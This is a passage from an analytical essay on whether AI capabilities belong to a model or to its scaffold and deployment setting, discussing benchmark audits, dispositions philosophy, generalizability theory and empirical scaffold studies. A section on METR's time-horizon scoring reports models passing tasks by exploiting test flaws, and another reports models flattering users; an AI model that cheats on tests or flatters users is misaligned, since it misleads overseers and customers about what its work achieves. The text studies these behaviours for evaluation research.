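- *Deployment level*: how the whole system works within an organisation's workflow, rules and oversight.

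In their view, evidence from one level is enough to support claims at that level but gives "only an upper bound" for claims at any higher level. That is wrong if it means a system never does better than tests of its model suggest. Adding a calculator can raise a system's score, and in their own experiment with 180 transcripts, one scaffold made one model much better at helping users check its answers. A poor result at the response level may only mean that nobody has built a suitable scaffold yet.

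Their audit of sixteen benchmarks found most of the evidence at the response level. Two coders scored each benchmark on eight aspects of interaction, giving 0 if it ignored the aspect, 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it explicitly measured it. The coders, who had not written the paper, worked independently and had to support every score above 0 with a quotation from the benchmark's own paper. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores.

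The coders found that no benchmark scored help with checking an answer, and only one received more than 0 for letting users control how the model reaches its answer. That benchmark, τ-bench, received a 1. It tests tool-using agents in conversations where they must follow a set of policies. Three others examine different parts of interaction. CURATe tests whether a model remembers and uses personal facts that affect a user's safety, Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification when it should, and Common Ground tests whether partners in a joint puzzle repair misunderstandings. Realistic data was not enough to earn a high score. WildBench takes its tasks from more than a million real conversations, but it marks single responses against a checklist, and it received 0 on six of the eight aspects.

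The result for checking answers depends in part on a judgement call. One coder gave a 1 to HELM, the evaluation framework that Harding and Sharadin criticise, because it includes measures of explanation. The other thought these measures serve researchers, not users, and the lower score stood. A more serious limitation is that the coders recorded what benchmarks measure, not what their scores can predict. Models that score well on truthfulness might also be good at helping people check answers. The coders worked from papers and documentation and ran no models, so they couldn't test this.

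A practical objection is that fixed tests are cheap to repeat on a large scale and let researchers compare models from different companies. If every product needs its own evaluation, such comparisons may become impossible. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparisons matter, but say current practice often prioritizes them over validity. They propose running every model through the same small set of scaffolds. Researchers would then report that model M scored X on certain dimensions under scaffold S in context C, rather than that M is aligned.

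This would make results comparable, but only for the chosen scaffolds, which may suit some models better than others. Harding and Sharadin object to HELM's uniform prompts and could object to this on the same grounds.

Another objection is that companies already measure their products in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that figures such as clicks and customer retention show whether a product serves the company's goals, but not whether users can check its output.

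### Keys, locks and a defended city

The arguments so far are compatible with the model having capabilities of its own. To show that it has none, someone would have to show that capabilities depend on surroundings. The earlier argument about the wrapped glass, which compared it with an unpacked duplicate, assumed that dispositions depend only on what an object is like in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis held that this is true of all dispositions.

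The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can have one while an exact duplicate in other surroundings lacks it. One of her examples, which comes from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that opens a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Another example is a city that bombers could destroy until its inhabitants build a defence system outside it that shoots down every hostile plane. McKitrick says the city is then no longer vulnerable.

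Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects both examples. He says the key keeps its disposition to open the door because it would do so if someone put the old lock back. The disposition comes from the key's shape and solidity, which don't depend on any lock. Likewise, the city remains vulnerable because bombers could destroy it if the defences were gone. As with the glass in its packing, the circumstances only prevent the dispositions from taking effect.

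McKitrick and Park agree about what happens to the key and the door but disagree about how to describe it. Whether the disposition counts as extrinsic depends largely on how one names it. "Opens this door" refers to a particular door, whose lock may change, while "opens locks of this shape" does not. The same is true of AI systems. Suppose a developer runs two copies of the same weights and gives one of them access to a shop's payment system. Only that copy can refund the shop's customers, so this ability is extrinsic by McKitrick's test. But given the receipt and the rules, both copies can work out how much the shop owes a customer.

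The defended city closely resembles Harding and Sharadin's model with a perfect content filter, but McKitrick says the city isn't vulnerable, while Harding and Sharadin say the model can still produce hate speech. Both verdicts sound natural, perhaps because people use the words for different purposes. People who ask whether a city is vulnerable usually want to know what would happen in an attack as things stand, whereas people who ask whether a glass is fragile want to know how to treat it wherever it goes. "Safe" is more like "vulnerable", which fits the claim about safety, and "can" is often more like "fragile".

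Even if McKitrick is right, she has shown only that some dispositions are extrinsic, and the claim about capabilities needs all of them to be. An object and its surroundings can also both contribute to a response. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) adopts the philosopher C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs: x is disposed to respond to y, y is disposed to respond to x, and they produce the response together. A key and its lock are such a pair, and so are a model and a calculator. Each keeps its own disposition when they are apart.

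### Photocopiers and ships

Research on situated cognition, which studies how thinking depends on tools and circumstances, offers another kind of support. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people using an unfamiliar photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and tracked the users' progress through signals such as button presses. It could not detect the users looking at the machine, talking, and guessing what its instructions meant, so it sometimes treated a mistake as a correct step, and the users then misunderstood its next instruction.

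Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource and work out what to do as circumstances arise. This is a reason not to predict what people will do from their plans alone, so it supports something like the claim about evidence. It doesn't suggest that people have no abilities of their own. She explains the trouble partly by the users' ability to make sense of the situation in ways the machine could not.

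Edwin Hutchins, also an anthropologist, studied navigation on a US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their directions by telephone. One sailor wrote the figures in a log, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The team repeated this every few minutes, and no single member did the whole calculation. Hutchins argued that the group and its instruments formed a system with cognitive properties that its members didn't have.

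He also described how tools change the task. Navigators know that a ship's speed in knots is roughly the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes, so a ship that covers 1,500 yards in that time is making about 15 knots. The rule replaces a hard calculation with an easy one, so using it doesn't make a sailor better at long division.

Hutchins's work gives good reason to think that a capability can belong to a group together with its tools, and that testing the members separately could miss it. But the individual sailors also had skills, which they could take to another ship. The program that has a model multiply single digits and does the rest itself is a similar case.

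Even the simplest test of a model needs software to choose tokens, so nobody ever observes a model without a scaffold. Someone could cite this to defend the claim that capabilities exist only in a setting, but a glass is fragile before the blow that shows it. The claim also makes it hard to explain why neither medical product could produce sensible text about drugs if a developer replaced its weights with random numbers and left its scaffold and users unchanged.

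A weaker version of the view holds only that a claim such as "this model can diagnose pneumonia" is incomplete without a setting. This is easier to defend, but taken strictly it would require a lot of testing. With 20 scaffolds and 30 kinds of use, a developer would have 600 combinations to test for every model, and each new scaffold would add 30 more. A developer who tests only a few combinations assumes that the results are evidence about the rest, which is reasonable only if performance varies between settings in some regular way.

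## The view that a capability is a profile across settings

If performance varies between settings in a regular way, a developer can learn a lot from a few tests. The developer with 20 scaffolds and 30 kinds of use has 600 combinations to score. If each scaffold adds or removes the same number of points whatever the use, 49 well-chosen tests of a model are enough to work out all 600 scores. One test covers a starting combination, 19 cover the other scaffolds and 29 cover the other uses.

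On the view that a capability is a profile, the word "capability" should refer to a model's stable pattern of success across stated settings, much as some psychologists describe a personality by what a person does in each kind of situation. The profile belongs to the model, because another model in the same settings would have a different one, but it can't be described without naming the settings.

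### Slices and prerequisites

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, by engineers at the Chinese company Baidu, defines capability over groups of test questions, which it calls capability slices. The questions in a slice share four features: the information the model works from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer must take. A single wrong answer is poor evidence of what a model can do, since the question may be ambiguous or the model may have made a one-off mistake. A whole benchmark is too coarse because it mixes questions with different demands.

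The engineers gave a model further training, and its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. They looked at the form of its answers and found that it often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because an error in the training set-up had stopped it from learning when to end its text. Correcting the error raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. The four features mostly describe questions, though, so slices leave out much of what "setting" covers here, such as the users and the oversight.

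Another approach keeps the task fixed and changes the help that the model receives. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested 12 models that can process images and video. They split ten tasks into 46 smaller ones, some of which depend on others. To put photographs from several cameras in order, for example, a model may first have to work out where each camera was. They measured performance on the later steps under three conditions:

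- *Natural capability*: the model receives no help with the earlier steps.
- *Intrinsic capability*: the prompt supplies correct answers to the earlier steps.
- *Resilience capability*: the prompt supplies wrong answers to them.

Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks, with an average accuracy of 0.41. When given correct answers to the earlier steps, they reached 0.72. Much of their apparent weakness in reasoning therefore came from mistakes made before the reasoning began. Spatial tasks improved less, from 0.56 to 0.67. Being given wrong answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks, but 10 of the 12 did slightly better on cognitive tasks with wrong answers than with none.

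On the profile view, the score with correct answers is only one of three and is no more real than the others, although the name "intrinsic capability" suggests that it is. Each score is relevant to a different product. A model whose users supply reliable facts works under something like the second condition, while a model with a faulty search tool works under something like the third.

### Model, setting and interaction effects

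Statisticians have a standard way to describe how scores depend on two things at once. They write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + setting effect + interaction effect

The model effect is how far a model's average score lies above or below the overall average, and the setting effect is how far a setting's average score does. The interaction effect is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both of these effects.

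Imagine that a tester tries two models in a bare test, as agents that use tools, and with lay users, who have no expertise and ask questions in their own words. Here is one set of invented scores:

| | Bare test | Agent | Lay users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 75 | 55 | 35 | 55 |

The model effects are +5 for A and −5 for B, and the setting effects are +20, 0 and −20. Adding these to the overall average of 55 reproduces every score exactly, so the interaction is zero. For example, A's score with lay users is 55 + 5 − 20 = 40. The bare test score is a poor estimate of how well either model will do with lay users, but it correctly predicts which will do better. If the pattern holds for other models, the tester can use a new model's score in one setting to predict its scores in the other two. A model that scores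 85 in the bare test should score 65 as an agent and 45 with lay users.

Now suppose that B copes better with the change of setting:

| | Bare test | Agent | Lay users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 75 | 62.5 | 50 | 62.5 |

A scores 10 points higher than B in the bare test and 20 points lower with lay users. Adding the model and setting effects to the overall mean gives 62.5 − 2.5 + 12.5 = 72.5 for A in the bare test, but A scored 80, so the interaction effect there is +7.5. For A with lay users it is −7.5, and B's interaction effects have the opposite signs. A new model that scores 85 in the bare test might lose 40 points with lay users, as A does, or only 10, as B does.

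To find how much each part contributes, the tester squares its effect on each of the six scores and adds up the squares. This gives 37.5 for the model, 625 for the setting and 225 for the interaction, or about 4%, 70% and 25% of the total variation. In the first table the shares are 9%, 91% and zero. A company's choice of model can still matter despite the 4% share, because the interaction also comes from differences between the models and would disappear if A and B were identical.

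This lets researchers measure much of what is disputed about capabilities. A large model effect favours the view that capabilities belong to the model. If the setting effect is large and the interaction small, test scores are a poor guide to how well models perform in other settings but a good guide to how they rank. If the interaction is large, a score in one setting is little help in choosing a model for another. There is evidence that rankings of real models sometimes change between settings. The profile view is compatible with a large interaction only if the interaction follows some rule. One such rule would be that models that have learned to ask follow-up questions lose consistently fewer points with lay users.

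An interaction can also come from the scale used for scoring. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so a scaffold may seem to help a strong model less than a weak one, and measuring success on another scale might remove the difference. But a reversal in ranking, like the one between A and B, remains on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

### How many settings are enough

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to study how far a measurement depends on its conditions. A student's mark on an essay, for instance, depends partly on who marks it. The theory treats the conditions in a study as a sample from a larger set, and estimates how well results from the sample represent the whole set. For models compared by their average over n settings, with other sources of error ignored, the generalizability coefficient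 is

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/n)

V(model) is the variance of the models' long-run averages over all the settings of interest, and V(interaction) is the variance of the interaction effects. If they are 25 and 75, then G is 25/(25 + 75) = 0.25 for one setting and 25/(25 + 12.5) = 0.67 for six. G reaches 0.80 with twelve settings. More settings help because an interaction that favours a model in one setting may disadvantage it in another.

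These variances are not the percentages from the second table. A model can have a higher average because the chosen settings happen to suit it, and the estimate of V(model) corrects for this. For the second table the corrected estimate falls below zero, which researchers report as zero, so B's lead of 5 points is no evidence that it would lead over a larger set of settings. With one score for each combination, researchers also can't separate the interaction from random error, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out in a study of automated essay marking. They need repeated tests to tell the two apart.

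G leaves out the setting effect because that effect raises or lowers every model's score equally. But the effect matters when deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard, such as 60% correct. For such decisions, researchers use a second coefficient, which *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates by adding the effects of the conditions to the error. In the first table, G is 1, but the second coefficient is 0.11 for a single setting.

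Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used the theory to study models' stated preferences. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, in five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. For the other five, G was 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The interaction with the format accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty. This was a small independent project about preferences, and it kept the deployment context fixed, so it shows how much prompt formats can matter but provides no evidence about products.

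Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, comes closer to real use. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold by itself explained only 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, partly because scaffolds helped in some cases and harmed in others. Yet for one model on one benchmark, the share of safe answers differed by 47.5 percentage points between scaffolds. For the five models with complete data, G, the reliability of a single score, was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.879). Gringras projects 0.51 for a study with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. Because the interval is so wide, the single score could be nearly useless or very reliable, and he concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on that score.

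Adding questions to a test doesn't solve this problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) estimates how G would change for a probe measurement if researchers collected more data. G would approach only 0.021 with unlimited test items, compared with 0.541 with unlimited wrappers, the prompts around the items.

### What a finite number of tests can certify

A high G means that an average is likely to hold over similar settings, but performance in any one of them may still differ from it. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They define a capability as a summary of how a model performs over a stated family, so whether a model counts as capable can depend on the family. They also call it "an intrinsic property of a model with respect to an intended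 task family", so the capability belongs to the model, but someone must still state the conditions.

Their positive result is about average performance in several environments. Suppose that 80% of the questions at one clinic are simple and 20% are complex, while a second clinic has the opposite mix but is otherwise identical. The tester can draw a single set of questions, half simple and half complex, and reweight the results for each clinic. For the first clinic, each simple question counts 1.6 times and each complex one 0.4 times. If the model gets 90% of the simple questions and 50% of the complex ones right, its estimated accuracy is 82% at the first clinic and 58% at the second.

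The number of tests depends on how much the environments overlap. If a question has probability p(z) in an environment and q(z) in the shared pool, its weight is p(z)/q(z). The χ² divergence is the average squared difference between this weight and 1, taken over the pool. The tester chooses the pool that makes the largest divergence for any environment as small as possible, and that value is the χ²-radius, V. For the two clinics it is 0.36. To estimate performance in all m environments to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to run a number of tests proportional to

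(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

If the environments have no questions in common, V is m − 1, and the tester saves nothing by pooling them.

The reweighting works only if the model does equally well on the same question at both clinics. If the second clinic puts the model in a different scaffold, its score on the same question may change. The question is then in effect a different test at each clinic, and the environments no longer overlap. The result therefore helps more with products that differ in the questions people ask than with products that differ in their software.

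Wu and colleagues' negative result is about claims that allow few or no exceptions, such as the claim that a model can add any two numbers. There are about 1.1 trillion pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. Suppose one model adds them all correctly, and another fails on 2,001 consecutive pairs somewhere in the list. A million tests have only about a 0.2% chance of including one of the failures, so the second model will almost certainly get a perfect score too. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for logic circuits of limited size. They expect something similar to be true of neural networks but have not proved it.

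The proof assumes that the tester can see only the model's answers and that errors can be confined to a small region of inputs. Wu and colleagues give an example where the second assumption fails. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so 20 random tests would miss a wrong one about once in a million times. If researchers knew that a language model's mistakes had to be similarly widespread, a modest test could support a much stronger claim, but they would probably need evidence from inside the model to know that.

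### Moving a result to another setting

A developer often has good results from one setting and wants to use them in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the problem transportability. One of their examples is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment helps 20% of younger people and 5% of older people. If half the population of Los Angeles is older, it helps 12.5% overall. If three quarters of New Yorkers are older, it should help 8.75% of them. The calculation is

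effect in New York = Σ (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers of age z)

It is valid only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities.

Researchers can't always tell from the statistics alone whether to adjust a result. In their next example, nobody has recorded people's ages, but both cities have data on language skills, which vary with age and don't influence the treatment. The result from Los Angeles needs adjusting if New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learn languages earlier. The data on skills could look identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ.

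Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a diagram of causes and effects, and mark every part that may work differently in the two populations. A researcher who leaves a part unmarked is claiming that it works the same way in both. If every part is marked, the researcher can't apply any experimental result from one population to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

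For an AI system, only differences that affect success matter. If the mix of cases differs, the developer has to know the new mix. For everything else that affects success, the developer needs a reason to think it works the same way in both settings. Suppose a medical assistant's test recorded its accuracy separately for complete and incomplete messages. If the product's users leave out facts more often, the developer can count each kind of message and reweight the two accuracies. If the product's scaffold also shortens long messages before the model receives them, the old accuracies may no longer apply, and counting messages won't correct them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises the same issue for methods that alter a model's activations to make it more honest, and says that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these tools.

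### Who chooses the settings?

One objection is that a profile depends on which settings the tester chooses, so a company could choose the ones that make its model look best. In the second table, B leads by 65 to 60. If the tester had used five settings, three of which gave the same scores as the bare test, A would have led by 68 to 67. The same thing happens with real data. Gringras's estimate of G rose from 0.251 to 0.58 when he left out the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and it fell to 0 when he put back data he had excluded.

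Defenders can reply that the choice changes the summary but not the separate results. A scores 40 with lay users whatever other settings the tester includes. Gringras recommends publishing a matrix with a result for each benchmark in each configuration, and a hospital could then give most weight to the configurations that resemble its own. People who hold that capabilities belong to the model face a similar choice, because they must decide whether Harding and Sharadin's background conditions may include a calculator.

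The reply implies that if the second table is all the evidence there is, the question "which model is more capable?" has no answer until someone says what the model is for. Defenders of the profile view accept this, but people who want one number for a public ranking or a law may not.

### Settings nobody foresaw

Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows the whole family of tasks in advance. Generalizability theory assumes that the tested settings are a fair sample of the ones that matter, but testers usually pick convenient ones. People also connect models to tools that didn't exist when the models were tested. Someone who thinks capabilities belong to the model can object that its weights already contain whatever will make it succeed with those tools, and that a profile of tested settings leaves this out.

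One answer is that a profile can include untried settings. It would then consist of facts about how the model would perform in each setting, whether or not anyone knows them. On both views, the weights would help determine performance in every setting, and the remaining disagreement would mainly be over whether "capability" refers to the pattern of performance or to its cause in the weights.

A profile across tested settings still doesn't tell a developer how a model will perform in a new one. Many new settings combine familiar features, however, and a tester can hold back some settings, predict their scores from the others and compare the predictions with the actual results. If the predictions fail, the profile isn't regular enough to be useful for those settings. And if a new tool changes how the model reaches its answers, Pearl and Bareinboim's analysis doesn't justify applying the old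 results. A single capability score would be no better, since it would rest on the same tests.

A company that controls its product can keep to the settings it has tested and run new tests before it changes the scaffold. A company that publishes its model's weights needs something like the Frontier Model Forum's safety margin.

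## Whether test scores carry over to products and users

Most people choose a model without testing it in their own setting. They rely on published scores, which usually come from tests of the model alone. Several research groups have measured the same models in two or more settings, or have given models to people and recorded how well they did. Their results often differ from the published scores, but not every difference is evidence against testing models on their own. If a setting lowers every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same, but an interaction effect, where the setting affects some models more than others, can change it. And if a trial requires people to do something the test didn't measure, a poor result doesn't show that the test was wrong about what it did measure.

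### The same questions through an API and a chat product

Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once through the API and once through the chat website. The questions came from nine benchmarks, six on general knowledge and reasoning and the other three on social bias, obscure facts and flattery. Websites don't accept questions in bulk, so the researchers used a shortened version of the six general benchmarks, with 858 questions instead of 28,659.

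The researchers tried to keep everything else the same. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and started a new chat for every question. They also turned off tools such as web search. Gemini doesn't allow this, so in both conditions they told it not to search. They sent each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other, in case a company updated its model in between. They repeated everything five times between March and May 2026.

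All seven systems scored higher through the API than on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also more consistent through the API. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% on the website.

The size of the gap depended on the benchmark. On a set of science questions it was 0.3 points, although both scores were close to 99% and had little room to differ. On the flattery benchmark it was 11.9 points. This benchmark uses pairs of posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The writer is in the right in one post and, with the roles reversed, in the wrong in the other. A model fails if it takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6% of the pairs through the API but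 only 44.2% on the website. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points. The systems therefore lost little of their measured ability on the websites, while their tendency to flatter changed much more.

The ranking of the systems also changed. Wang and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. Scores on the benchmark of obscure facts ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the correlation was 0.96. When scores are close together, a shift of one or two points is enough to reorder the systems. The reordering matters for a leaderboard, but a customer loses little by choosing a system that is really one point worse.

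Bunching doesn't explain the correlation of only 0.50 for flattery, since API scores ranged from 67.6% to 86.6%. GPT 5.3 Instant ranked last of the seven systems through the API but third on the website, because its score hardly changed while the other six fell by 8 to 28 points. This is an interaction effect, and it would mislead a customer who used API scores to find the system least likely to flatter.

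Wang and colleagues also claim that moving to the website can lower scores as much as "downgrading a full model version". GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 4.6 points on the website, while GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. But that average counts the size of each difference regardless of which version did better, and GPT 5.4 Instant scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks. The comparison therefore shows how large the website gap is, but not that customers lose the benefit of an upgrade.

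The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. For five systems, they added hidden instructions that other people had published and attributed to the companies. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the websites', but the average gap in accuracy hardly changed. The instructions often moved API scores much further from the websites' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 79.2% of the flattery pairs through the API and 68.1% on the website, and the instructions raised its API score to 88.0%. The published instructions may be incomplete or out of date. Changing how randomly the model chose its words made no significant difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks they tried, and changing how long it reasoned made a significant difference in only one of eight cases.

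Companies don't disclose exactly which weights answer questions on their websites, so Wang and colleagues matched each product to the closest model in the API. If a company uses slightly different weights on its website, then M changed as well as S, and some of the gap is a difference between two models. API scores would still be an unreliable guide to the product, but the audit would be weaker evidence that one model behaves differently in two settings. Only someone with access to the companies' systems could tell whether the gap comes from the model, the setting or both.

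### Memory between moves in ARC-AGI-3

A much larger difference appeared in a case where the weights were known to be the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and published both sets of scores on the same day in September 2026.

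In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
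|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different amounts of reasoning, but the gap is large in every row. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard scaffold with the most reasoning. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

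Two months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, OpenAI had explained why memory matters so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

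OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products. The test with the Standard scaffold therefore ran Sol in a way that few users would. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold because it gives models from every company the same minimal interface. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize had already appealed to fair comparison in its July reply to OpenAI. It also thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin's objection to HELM's uniform prompts also applies to the Standard scaffold. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

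People who think capabilities belong to the model can easily explain the gap by saying that Astra could solve nearly all the games all along but the Standard scaffold hindered it. The adapter gives the model back its own reasoning, much as a scaffold might let a model write out its partial products. Unlike a calculator, it does none of the work for the model. ARC Prize also tried a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a game set in a maze, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help.

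These results show that a bare test can greatly underestimate a model, but not that the ranking of models changes. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model, well above Sol's official 7.8%. Sol's 38.3% is higher still, but it comes from the public games, where Sol also did better in the official scaffold. To find out which model is better with good memory, someone would have to run both on the same games with their makers' preferred settings. Many people, including The Next Web by its own admission, made a similar mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the same scaffold, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

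### A scaffold that helps one model and not another

Vishwarupe and colleagues found clearer evidence of an interaction effect. None of the benchmarks they had audited scored whether an answer helps the user check it, so they measured this themselves. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Scout. Twelve questions lacked information needed for a good answer, and three were complete. Each model answered every question under four scaffolds, which produced 180 transcripts.

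The scaffolds were a plain chatbot and the three kinds of instruction from the conversations about potassium. Two coders then scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. An answer got 2 if it gave substantial help with checking, for instance by stating its assumptions and how to test them, 1 if it gave some help and 0 if it gave none. Where the coders disagreed, the lower score counted. These are the averages for the twelve incomplete questions:

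| | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Agree a plan | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help with checking raised Claude's score from 0.42 to the maximum on all twelve questions. It made no difference to GPT-4o, and Llama did best with no special instructions. A developer who tried only the plain chatbot would choose Llama, but Claude does far better with the checking instruction. If we split the variation among these twelve averages as in the previous section, about 18% comes from the models, 19% from the scaffolds and 63% from the interaction between the two.

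Each average comes from only twelve answers, so part of that 63% is due to chance, and Llama's differences between scaffolds are not statistically significant. GPT-4o's result also seems to conflict with the potassium conversation, in which the same kind of instruction did change the model's answer. But Vishwarupe and colleagues picked that conversation as an illustration, so the blind scores are better evidence.

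The experiment measured how models behave and did not test whether GPT-4o could help a user check an answer if asked directly. The results count against predicting a model's behaviour in one scaffold from its behaviour in another, but not against testing models in several scaffolds, because how readily a model follows this kind of instruction may be fairly stable. Claude's scores for help with checking averaged 0.79 on the incomplete questions and 0.75 on the complete ones, so its response to the instructions doesn't seem to depend much on whether the user has left something out.

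### Scoring a model that cheats

A change in scoring method can change the score even when the model, the scaffold and the answers stay the same. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task. In a June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three time horizons, each based on a different way of scoring such cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust.

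How evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a time horizon below eight hours, while counting it as success gives 70% and a horizon above eight hours. Leaving out the three tasks it cheated on gives four out of seven, or 57%.

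Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, because its customers can't use a program that only appears to work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate the most the model can do. The disagreement between the three horizons therefore shows that "completes the task" was not specific enough, and that a trait, the tendency to cheat, can affect a measurement of capability. It is not evidence that the capability changes with the setting.

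### Members of the public with a medical problem

When a model works with people, the result depends only partly on its answers. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, point out that a model's output may be one piece of evidence among many, or a draft decision that someone later revises. They suggest comparing the outcomes of the whole process with and without the model, and running shadowing studies, in which evaluators see the model's output but nobody acts on it.

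In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs help people make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical problems and imagined having them. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

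The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% partly reflects a change of task. The models working alone received the complete description, while those working with a participant received only what that person typed, which often left out important details. The participant then had to understand the reply and decide which of its suggestions to accept. The model mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, which means that many participants had the right answer on their screen but didn't report it.

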